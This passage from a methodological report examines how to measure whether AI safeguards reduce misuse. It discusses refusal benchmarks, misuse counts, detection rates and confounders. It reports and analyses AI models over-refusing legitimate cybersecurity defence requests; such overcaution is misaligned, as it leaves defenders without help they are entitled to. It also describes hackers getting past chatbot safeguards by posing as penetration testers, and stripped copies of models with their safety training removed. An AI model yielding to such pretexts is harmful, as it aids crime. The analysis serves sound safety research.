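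These figures are approximate. Random guessing would get a quarter of the four-option questions right, and correcting for that lowers the smallest model's ability score to 0.40 and the largest model's to 0.80, which widens the gap between them. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that models may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the product overstates the danger. Llama-3.3-70B complied much more often than the other Llama models before anyone altered it, so a single score doesn't describe a whole model family well.

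Rankings based on how much harmful help a model gives reflect both its willingness and its ability. Falcon3 could have come near the top of the terrorism benchmark because it refuses well, because it knows less than larger models, or both. The combined figure is appropriate for predicting misuse, but researchers need to separate willingness from ability to estimate what safety training achieves.

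### Refusals of legitimate users

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests, so researchers also need to know how often each model refuses people with legitimate purposes.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate of 11.2 percent for other requests. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for system hardening, which means making a system's settings more secure, and zero for analysing logs.

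Models refused users who said they were authorised to do the work more often (21.8 percent) than those who didn't (11.6 percent). In the terrorism benchmark, by contrast, models complied more often with users who claimed to be researchers than with users who openly declared a harmful purpose. The effect of a stated purpose may therefore depend on the subject and on which users are being compared.

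The ratio of 2.72 is less precise than it looks because, judging by the published rates, only about 120 of the prompts contained the attack-like words. Campbell and colleagues also identified refusals with software that searched for set phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses themselves, they counted 35 percent as refusals, while the software counted 50 percent. The two agreed on 80 percent of the responses, so about a third of the refusals the software counted were false alarms. If these were more common in answers about attacks, the true ratio is lower.

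Of the three models in the study, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. Later versions of Claude did best in both tests on violence, and Llama-3.3-70B was the unusually compliant model in the Safety Gap tests. A compliance rate may therefore partly measure a model's general tendency to refuse, rather than its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

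Suppose that product A refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of legitimate ones, while product B refuses 85 percent and 5 percent. B is much better at distinguishing the two, with a difference of 80 points against A's 50, but A still gives slightly less harmful help. A study of misuse should therefore report A's refusals of legitimate requests alongside its score for refusing harmful ones, rather than subtract them from it. Those refusals are a drawback of the protection and may have driven legitimate users away from the product.

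In cybersecurity, safeguards could lead to more successful attacks. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose models without safety training. Defenders who are refused help may then leave their systems open to attack. The evidence for this is still thin, because the study measured refusals and not what happened to the systems.

### A recommended set of measures

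No single index can represent all of this well. For each product, a study of misuse should record:

- The share of harmful requests that obtain usable help on the first attempt, with hedged compliance counted as help whenever the content is usable. Researchers should calculate it separately for each kind of misuse they plan to count, and word the requests as misusers would.
- The share that obtain such help within a fixed amount of effort, for instance an hour of a trained tester's time, and whether the provider blocks the account in that time.
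- The model's ability in the same subject, estimated from harmless questions or, where possible, from a version without safeguards that the developer tests internally.
- The share of legitimate requests on the same subject that the product refuses.

The testers should use ordinary accounts like those misusers have, record the date and version, and repeat the same prompts every month. If they also send the prompts directly to the model, they can estimate how much of the protection comes from the rest of the product. They should keep most of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them. About 400 varied requests for each kind of misuse would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. People should also check a random sample of the grades for every product, since automatic graders may make more mistakes with some models than with others.

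For common kinds of misuse, the first-attempt rate is a sensible main measure. Researchers should commit to it before they look at the misuse data, because with four measures and a dozen topics they could probably find a combination that fits by chance. The fixed-effort rate is a useful comparison. If misuse follows the first-attempt rate but not the fixed-effort rate, the safeguards are probably stopping mostly people who give up quickly.

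## Counting misuse

To estimate what safeguards achieve, researchers need to compare safeguard scores with a count of misuse, but nobody keeps a complete count. Developers, trackers, hotlines, police forces and academics each record some of the cases. They record a case only if someone notices it and recognises that AI played a role, and the chance of that differs greatly between models.

### Developers' own records

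Providers of closed models have the most direct evidence of misuse because they can examine the conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators review the activity, try to identify the person behind it, and ban the accounts involved. Anthropic publishes some of these cases in reports that name the product and often describe the misuse in detail. Because the company chooses which cases to publish, a drop from ten published cases in one year to five in the next would not show that misuse had halved.

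Totals of banned accounts cover more cases, but they don't equal the number of people or crimes involved. One fraudster may open 20 accounts, and some banned accounts belong to legitimate users. The total also rises when a company hires more investigators.

Some crimes involve more than one model. GNET describes how a small group used both Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, a theft revealed in February 2026. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. If Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the theft, adding their totals would count it twice. Researchers studying either product also need to know whether the group could have carried out the theft with the other one alone, which they can't learn from a case count.

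### Trackers of public cases

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known cases of terrorism, extremism and mass violence in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. About three cases per tool is far too few to tell whether people misuse well-protected tools less. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, writes in West Point's counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that arrests and prosecutions citing an AI model reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge.

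The tracker shows that AI was involved in these attacks, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed it. GNET discusses two cases. In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed fellow pupils in Pirkkala, Finland, after using AI to draft his manifesto and prepare the attack. The next month, a man was arrested in New York for throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks, and he claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET finds AI's specific impact hard to determine in such cases. The teenager might have written a manifesto and carried out the stabbing without AI, and the claim that AI helped make the New York bomb comes from the suspect.

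A case counts as an effect of weak safeguards only if the model gave help that the attacker could not easily have got elsewhere and a better-protected model would probably have withheld it. Trackers could record evidence on both points, such as whether the chat logs contain usable instructions and whether the attacker had already found the same material online. Without that evidence, nobody can say how many of the 70 deaths in attacks where someone used AI were caused by the AI.

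*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reports that some scholars regard terrorists' use of AI as experimental and the risk as overstated, while others see AI as a force multiplier. A list of 30 cases is compatible with either view.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, covers many more subjects. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, largely because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier ones. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

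Judging by the database's titles, the chance of identifying a model also depends heavily on the type of harm. Of the 11 new entries on chatbots and violence, self-harm or other personal risks, at least eight concern ChatGPT or the model behind it. In such cases, investigators and families can find chat logs on a phone or in an account. The 27 entries on fraud rarely name a model in the title, since the victim of a cloned voice or fake video cannot tell what software produced it.

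The OECD runs the largest tracker. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the tracker draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the events that concern AI into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some cases.

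In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,660 incidents and hazards. That total is a poor measure of misuse because it includes copyright disputes, exam cheating and mere warnings, such as a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. The monitor counts news events, whatever their size. The entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* covers around 3 million images, while another covers one attempted romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan, which bank staff and police stopped.

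The monitor can also count one event several times, because articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry. On December 4, 2026, it had two entries for what appears to be the same fall in the price of bitcoin. Conversely, the OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* combines many attacks and names no model. The language model that wrote the entry called AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots had supplied information to attackers, but this again shows only that AI was involved.

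The monitor is better suited to studying news coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it to track which kinds of harm get a growing or shrinking share of that coverage. Comparing coverage before and after November 2024 requires care, though, because the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models that month and is still reclassifying earlier events.

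### Complaints and hotline reports

Police and hotline figures don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. The 2025 figures for American fraud are the first to include AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 AI-related complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $893 million. Those complaints were about 2 percent of the total, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives as 1,008,597.

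The FBI's label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It would cover a complaint about a fake trading platform that advertised itself as AI-powered, even if the fraudsters used no AI, but not a complaint about an email written by a chatbot, unless the victim suspected that. The published figures also don't record which AI model was used.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
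|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, has the lowest share of the three. It often consists of a short, ordinary-looking email in which nobody would notice AI. Investment fraudsters often use fake videos of celebrities, which victims may recognise as AI afterwards. Fraudsters may also use AI less for email, and the complaints can't be used to separate the two explanations. Either way, the label is probably applied more often to voice and video tools than to the chatbots whose refusals a study would examine.

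The FBI goes further and says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved in investment fraud. It says the losses demonstrate this, because AI-related complaints made up $632 million of a total of more than $8 billion. The FBI may well be right about victims, but AI-related complaints would also be a small share of losses if most of these frauds involved no AI.

Researchers could ignore the label and count all fraud complaints, as the Dutch study counted all car thefts. But if AI plays a role in 6 percent of investment frauds and a new safeguard prevents a fifth of those, investment fraud complaints fall by only 1.2 percent. These complaints rose by 52 percent between 2024 and 2025, so a change that small would be impossible to see.

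Scaling the figures up for unreported crime doesn't solve this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud, cryptocurrency fraud and all online crime are each about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. It seems to have used the same multiplier for all three, which assumes that victims recognise AI fraud as such and report it as often as they report other fraud.

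The main source of data on child sexual abuse imagery is the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), to which US technology companies must report what they find. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million for 2025, 22 times the 2024 figure. However, Amazon's AI services submitted more than 1.1 million of these after finding suspected abuse imagery in training data, and those reports had no actionable information about offenders or victims. By August 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page listed more than 400,000 reports for 2025, six times the 2024 figure.

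About 182,000 of the reports concern people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse imagery, and these come closest to a count of misuse. More than 200,000 others contain too little information to show how anyone used AI. The breakdown by company doesn't identify models, and the company that reports an image may only have hosted it.

The same page shows how much AI-generated material companies miss. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The reporting companies labelled just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, so they recognised at most about 7 percent of the AI-generated files that they or NCMEC identified. The reporting form had no box for AI until October 2023, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

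### Forums, interviews and public posts

Academics and security companies also collect posts from underground forums where criminals discuss and sell tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas used such posts to study how cybercriminals use AI. The posts often name models, including stripped ones, but counting them measures discussion rather than crime, because sellers exaggerate what their tools can do, beginners ask questions they never act on, and careful criminals don't post.

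Interviews can give more detail about what people did and why. Ingram's *The handler was the app* discusses a Cambridge study from July 2026, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and the Islamic State's West African branch. An interviewer can ask which model someone used, what it refused and what they did next, and no other source covers all three. But former members who agree to talk may differ from those still active, and a sample of 27 can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse.

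When a chatbot answers in public, as Grok does on the social network X, outsiders can sample its output and grade it themselves. They know which model produced the output, and their count doesn't depend on the provider's monitoring. But the sample misses whatever people make in private, so if a provider restricts only the public channel, misuse may appear to stop when people have just moved it to private channels.

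### The detection rate

The detection rate is the share of actual misuse that a provider or observer notices and records. If M is the number of actual cases and d the detection rate, the number of reported cases is

R = M × d.

Suppose one developer has 100 cases of misuse, detects 40 percent of them and reports 40. Another has 300 cases, detects 5 percent and reports 15. The second developer looks safer although people misuse its model three times as often.

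Comparing a developer with its own past doesn't remove the problem. If the first developer's actual cases fall from 100 to 70 while its detection rate doubles to 80 percent, its reported cases rise from 40 to 56. Misuse has fallen by 30 percent and the reports have risen by 40 percent. With 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one,

R₁ / R₀ = (M₁ / M₀) × (d₁ / d₀).

If a researcher sees only the rise from 40 to 56 and believes that detection may have stayed the same or improved by up to a factor of two, they can conclude only that the change in misuse was between a 30 percent fall and a 40 percent rise.

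These errors don't average out, because safeguards and detection tend to improve together. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests also creates a record of them. Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic, which began alongside the model's new classifiers, probably raised detection too. Effective safeguards can therefore look useless or even harmful. But people who expect a refusal may split a request into innocent-looking parts. Detection then falls as the safeguards tighten, and the benefit looks larger than it is.

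Reporting rules can also change a whole country's figures. A US law enacted in 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. In 2025, reports of trafficking rose by 323 percent and reports of enticement by 158 percent. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the law and considers the trafficking figures a more realistic measure of how much trafficking had been occurring. It also noted that many reports from X.AI, the developer of Grok, lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred, and that the company's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. Anyone who uses these reports to study Grok in that period has to allow for the improvement.

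Some recorded cases aren't misuse. If p is the share that are genuine, the estimate of actual misuse becomes M = R × p / d, where R is the number of recorded cases and d is the share of all misuse that the provider detects. If a provider records 50 cases, 80 percent of them are genuine, and it detects 40 percent of all misuse, the estimate is 100 actual cases.

### Why misuse of downloaded models is almost invisible

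When people run a model on their own computers, no provider monitors its use, so the developer detects almost none of the misuse. The developer could have nothing to report even if people had used the model to commit a thousand crimes.

A developer's count of misuse may therefore fall simply because the developer publishes the model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. Until then, Moonshot could in principle observe everyone who used the model. Afterwards, anyone with enough hardware could run it where Moonshot couldn't observe them, and the people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to do so. A drop in misuse on Moonshot's service after the release would not show that misuse of Kimi K3 had fallen overall.

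Use of open-weight models still leaves some traces. Police find models on seized computers, users discuss them on forums, and hosting sites count downloads, though these counts don't show what people do with the models. Very large models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from companies that run open-weight models for customers. Hadley suggests in CTC Sentinel that these companies could check customers who run stripped models at scale. If the companies also kept comparable records of misuse, they would fill part of the gap in the data, but those records would not cover small models run on home computers.

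This seriously biases comparisons between closed and open-weight models. Raw counts from developers will nearly always make the open-weight model look safer, whatever its true record.

### Cases per what?

A count also needs a denominator. Suppose product A has 200 million users and 400 cases of misuse in a month, while product B has 10 million users and 60 cases. A has more misuse in total, but B has 6 cases per million users and A only 2. ChatGPT's prominence in the incident databases may likewise reflect its many users rather than weak safeguards. Similarly, the OECD says of its own monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

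The right denominator depends on the question. Cases per user or per request adjust for growth in a product's use. Successful cases per harmful attempt come closest to the request effect, but they leave out people whom the safeguards deterred from trying. Any of these rates can mislead, so a study should also report the plain count. For example, if B's refusals drive away half of its legitimate users and the 60 cases remain, its rate nearly doubles to 12 per million, although misuse hasn't changed.

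The numerator and denominator must also cover the same people. For 2025, NCMEC lists more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery and more than 30,000 of users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts. Dividing the first number by the second does not give a success rate, because someone who possesses an image may have got it from another person or made it with another company's model, and the attempts include only those that a company noticed.

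### Estimating the detection rate

Providers could estimate their detection rate by reviewing a random sample of conversations, including those their systems never flagged. The estimate is the share of misuse in the sample that monitoring had already caught. Misuse is rare, so the sample must be large. If misuse occurs in one conversation in 10,000, reviewers must read 100,000 conversations to find about ten cases. If monitoring had caught four of them, the estimate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 12 to 74 percent.

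Reviewers can count misuse more efficiently by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose that software ranks a million conversations and reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious. They find 50 cases, which implies about 500 in that group. They also read 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find one case, which implies about 99 more. The total is roughly 600, so if monitoring had caught 240 cases, its detection rate would be about 40 percent. Because the estimate for the larger group is based on a single case, chance in that count alone means the detection rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 48 percent.

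Reviewers also have to judge intent from the text, which is hard when a fraudulent email looks like any other sales email. Reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and outsiders can do it only if the provider gives them access.

Outside auditors can instead create the misuse. They open, say, 50 ordinary accounts, imitate the behaviour of known offenders and see how many the provider flags. If it flags 20, the detection rate is 40 percent, give or take 14 points. Because auditors can run the same test on several companies, their results could correct a comparison between developers, which no company's internal review can do by itself. The test's accuracy depends on how closely the auditors imitate real offenders, who may be more careful or much clumsier. The provider also must not know which accounts to watch for.

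A third method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two independent lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. If one source records n₁ cases, another records n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Suppose a provider has recorded 40 people who used its model for fraud. Police, working separately, have found 30, and 12 of them, or 40 percent, are also on the provider's list. If the provider also recorded 40 percent of the people the police missed, the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. With numbers this small, the 95 percent range is roughly 65 to 130.

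The method requires that a case's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, which often isn't true here. If the provider tips off the police, or if both notice the most careless offenders, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. Six extra matches from tip-offs would raise m to 18 and lower the estimate to 67. Anthropic lists intelligence partners and open sources among the ways it finds cases, so its list isn't independent of theirs. Two trackers that read the same newspapers would overlap heavily and wrongly suggest that hardly any cases were missing. NCMEC's staff see only files that someone has already reported, so comparing their labels with the companies' can't provide an estimate of all AI-made imagery in circulation.

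With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of this dependence. But they need to know when two records concern the same person, which companies can rarely establish today. Heath proposes a shared channel through which AI companies, platforms and governments would report terrorist misuse and check one another's information. The channel is meant for prevention, but it would also make this matching possible if each record showed who found the case first. Matching can't reveal people whom none of the sources could have found, so the estimate would still exclude users of downloaded models.

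Until providers publish detection rates, researchers should prefer outcomes recorded by someone other than the provider. When they have to use a provider's counts, they should show how much the detection rate would have to change to overturn the result.

### The most usable measure for each harm

| Harm | Most usable measure | Does it identify the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images that a chatbot posts publicly | Random samples of the posts | Yes | Misses images made in private |
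| AI-made abuse imagery of children | Hotline reports about people who made, tried to make or possessed it | The reporting company only | Changes in companies' reporting |
| Fraud | Victims' complaints and losses, by type of fraud | No | Victims often can't tell whether AI played a role |
| Cybercrime | Providers' case records, corrected with an audited detection rate | Yes | Few audits, and some crimes involve several models |
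| Terrorism and mass violence | Court files and chat logs behind the public trackers | Often | Too few cases to compare models |
| Any misuse of downloaded models | Forum posts, interviews and seized computers | Sometimes | No reliable total or denominator |

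## Comparing different models

Strict and loose models differ in what they can do, what they cost and who uses them, as well as in how often they refuse. The most obvious study, which would sort models by their refusal scores and see whether people misuse the strict ones less, can therefore easily give the wrong answer.

### How the order can reverse

Suppose that in one year a strict model has 100 million users and 20 recorded incidents of misuse, while a loose model has 5 million users and 4 incidents. The loose model has four times as many recorded incidents per user. But most users would never misuse either model, so a fairer comparison might count only those who intend harm. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the strict model's users and 5 percent of the loose model's.

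| | Strict model | Loose model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Incidents | 20 | 4 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Users who intend harm | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Incidents per million such users | 20 | 16 |

Now the strict model looks slightly worse. The order reverses whenever the share of users who intend harm is more than four times as high on the loose model. If the loose model's share were 2 percent instead of 5, its rate would be 40 per million, and it would look twice as bad as the strict model. Nobody knows these shares for real products, so incident counts alone can't show which model is better protected.

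The counts are also small, so from chance alone, the fourfold difference per user has a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 12 times. Even if we knew exactly what share of each model's users intend harm, the loose model's rate per such user could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.4 times the strict model's.

### When loose safeguards attract misusers

Dividing by the number of people who intend harm creates a new problem, because some of them may have chosen the loose model for its weak safeguards. Suppose that if this model had strict safeguards, only 1 percent of its users, or 50,000 people, would have intended harm. At the strict model's rate of 20 incidents per million such people, they would have caused one incident. Suppose also that the loose safeguards attracted another 200,000 such people and raised the model's misuse from one incident to four. The rate per intending user leaves out this increase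 because its denominator includes the newcomers as if they would have come anyway.

The net effect depends on what the newcomers would have done otherwise. If they would have done nothing harmful, the loose safeguards added three incidents. If they would all have used the strict model and misused it at its usual rate, they would have caused four incidents there, and the total would have been 25 instead of 24. In that case, the loose safeguards moved misuse from one product to another without increasing it.

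Researchers should adjust for the harmful intent that a product's users would have had anyway, but not for people drawn to the product by its loose safeguards. These two groups are hard to separate using user data from a single point in time. Researchers who can't separate them should report both the rate per user and the rate per user who intends harm, and explain that the first may exaggerate the effect of a product's safeguards and the second may hide part of it.

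Some sorting of this kind happens. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that sellers often repackaged uncensored models so they didn't have to collect data and train their own. Two of the services advertised their lack of censorship. Switching models can also be very easy. Buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from most major developers, do it by changing one string of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

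Even so, most OpenRouter customers seem to stay with one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data. But most of these applications are presumably legitimate, and a fraudster who picks a permissive model at the start doesn't need to switch.

### The other confounders

Several other differences can bias the comparison. In the table, "weaker" means the difference makes safeguards look less effective than they are, and "stronger" means it makes them look more effective than they are.

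| Confounder | Likely difference | Safeguards look |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strict models are often more capable | Weaker |
| Number of users | Strict models often have more users | Weaker in raw counts, but stronger per user if the extra users are mostly harmless |
| Kind of users | Loose models probably have a larger share who intend harm | Stronger |
| Price | Loose models are often cheaper | Stronger |
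| Language and country | Loose models may have more users in places that English-language trackers cover badly | Weaker, unless those places also have much more organised crime |
| Built-in ways to publish output | Varies by product | Stronger if the loose product has them, weaker if the strict one does |
| Press attention | Strict products are often the best known | Weaker |
| Other safety spending | Developers of strict models often also pay for more monitoring and bans | Stronger, unless the monitoring mainly brings more cases to light |

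The bias from capability probably depends on the crime. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 41 percent of the entries it mapped for stripped models on the hosting site Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a laptop or home graphics card. Such a model may cause little harm because it isn't much help to a criminal. Capability at advanced hacking can differ greatly even between recent models from one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser in 98 percent of trials, compared with 52 percent for Opus 5.

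Capability may matter less for simpler requests. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested many models over whole conversations and found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more harmful help. Uncensored models gave more, but even the most helpful models rarely did better than a basic internet search.

Price differences can also be very large. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while 10a Labs found Venice.ai selling an uncensored model for $0.20. A scammer generating messages in bulk might choose the cheaper model even if both had the same safeguards. The bias would reverse if the strict product were a free consumer app and the loose one required a subscription or an expensive computer.

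Researchers have some data on what kind of users each model has. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, such as programming and translation, and publishes how much each model handles in each category. A study could compare models within programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic. But that category includes malware as well as ordinary software, so the comparison would control for users' occupations but not their intentions.

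The same image does more harm, and more people notice it, when a chatbot posts it to a social network than when it stays on someone's computer. Ease of access has a similar effect. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where people without technical skills can use uncensored models by chatting with a bot. If people misuse these bots more than a model they have to install, weak safeguards may be only part of the reason.

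Press attention is harder to adjust for. When a crime involves ChatGPT, the headline is likely to name it, while a crime involving an obscure stripped model may be reported as involving only "AI". A product known for being permissive may also attract reporters looking for failures, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

Other safeguards make it especially hard to estimate the effect of safety training. On Anthropic's Fable 5.1, one system screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and suspicious conversations go to a second model, which can block them. Researchers who compare this product with one that has only safety training may credit Anthropic's training with preventing misuse that its filters stopped.

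These biases point in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Regression and matching

Researchers usually deal with confounders by regression adjustment. They fit an equation that predicts misuse from the safeguards and the confounders together, for example:

log(expected cases) = log(users) + a + b × S + c × capability + d × price + …

Here S is the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and b measures how misuse changes with S when the other listed factors stay the same. If b is 2, a rise in S from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies expected misuse by e^(2 × 0.3), or about 1.8.

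Matching is a simpler alternative. The researcher pairs each loose model with a strict one that has similar capability, price and users, then averages the difference in misuse across pairs. This avoids assuming a particular equation, but it requires models that are actually similar.

Neither method works well with a few dozen models. Suppose we have 15 strict and 15 loose models and divide each of the eight confounders into just two levels, such as high and low price. That gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If each confounder were evenly split and unrelated to the others, we would expect fewer than one of the 225 possible pairs to match on all eight. Real confounders are related, and matches are even rarer when the strict models are also the expensive, capable and famous ones.

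Regression will often still produce an estimate in this situation, but the estimate will depend heavily on the chosen equation. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per variable, so 30 models would be enough for about three variables, including the safeguards.

Even 30 overstates how much information there is, because models from one developer share training methods, policies and staff. The effective number of independent observations is roughly

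n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number per developer and ρ is the correlation between models from the same developer. With 30 models from six developers and a correlation of 0.8, it is about seven. Observing every model for 50 weeks would give 1,500 rows of data, but still only six developers.

*StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in text written by language models, ran into this limit. It covered one to six models per developer, and only one model for five of the developers, so it reported no statistical tests between developers. The number of harmful associations ranged from 21 to 38 among Anthropic's models alone, and from 20 to 45 across all models, so researchers can't safely use one model to represent a developer.

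Comparing only models from the same developer would remove the effect of anything the developer does equally for all of them, such as employing investigators. But developers often change capability and safeguards in the same release, so the comparison would still mix the effects of the two. No adjustment can remove the effect of unmeasured factors, such as the share of users who intend harm.

### An open-weight model and its stripped copy

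Researchers can compare two models that have few differences to begin with, instead of adjusting for many. An open-weight model and a copy with its safety training removed are a close match. They have nearly the same knowledge, languages and hardware requirements, both are free to download, and no provider monitors either of them on a home computer. Comparing them also isolates the effect of safety training better than most comparisons do, because there are no filters to affect the results.

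The two models may differ in more than their safety training, because stripping it out can also make a model's answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripping by retraining did more damage to ordinary answers than editing the weights directly. The comparison is also between full safety training and almost none, so it can't show what a moderate improvement in training would achieve.

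Differences between the models' users are a bigger problem. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. To estimate an effect, we would need the same classification for applications built on the original models. Even if 5 percent of those were malicious, the 20-point difference would reflect both people who would have built malicious tools anyway and chose an uncensored model, and people who built them only because an uncensored model was available.

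Popularity also depends on convenience. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30 percent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its inclusion in the default library of Ollama, a program for running models at home. An original model and its stripped copy could therefore appear in different numbers of applications because one is easier to install.

Even if every case of misuse were counted, comparing the original model with the stripped copy could overstate how much misuse safety training prevents. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. If only the original existed, 60 of them would succeed despite its refusals. Once a stripped copy is available, all 100 use it and succeed. The researcher sees 100 cases with the stripped copy and none with the original, but only 40 would have been prevented if the stripped copy had not been available. Because the same people can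 choose either model, misuse of one affects misuse of the other.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos match even more closely in some respects, because they share the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists a single price for the two versions released on November 9. Because both come from the same company, its policies and investigators are largely the same too.

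Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so they also have identical safety training. Comparing them therefore gives no estimate of what that training achieves. At best, it can show the effect of Fable's filters, which Mythos lacks.

Fable's filters also pass blocked requests to a weaker model, which for Fable 5.1 is usually Opus 4.8. The filters triggered consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Comparing hacking through Fable and Mythos would therefore mean comparing Mythos with a less capable model, even though the two products share weights.

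The users differ most of all, because people who want Mythos for security work have to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, but they have to show a government-issued photo ID.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. It normally allows up to 75 users per organisation and requires background checks.
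- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

All tiers prohibit uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, and participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data. Someone planning a crime is unlikely to apply, and would be easy to identify afterwards if they did. A raw comparison would therefore probably show less misuse of Mythos than of Fable, which would make the filters look useless or even harmful.

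There are also too few Mythos users to measure rare misuse. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 users, and those users misused the model at the strict model's rate from the earlier example, we would expect 0.015 incidents per year. Even a rate 100 times higher would produce only 1.5 incidents per year.

| Feature | Open-weight model and stripped copy | Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nearly the same | The same, but Fable diverts some requests to a weaker model |
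| Safety training | Different | The same |
| Filters | Usually none on a home computer | Different |
| Price | The same | The same |
| Users | Self-selected | Selected by Anthropic |
| Count of misuse | Almost none | Possible, but only by Anthropic |

### Looking for an instrument

An instrument is something that changes a model's safeguards, affects misuse only through them, and is unrelated to the other causes of misuse. With a good instrument, researchers don't have to measure every confounder, because they use only the variation in safeguards that the instrument produced.

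The simplest estimate is

effect = difference in misuse / difference in safeguards,

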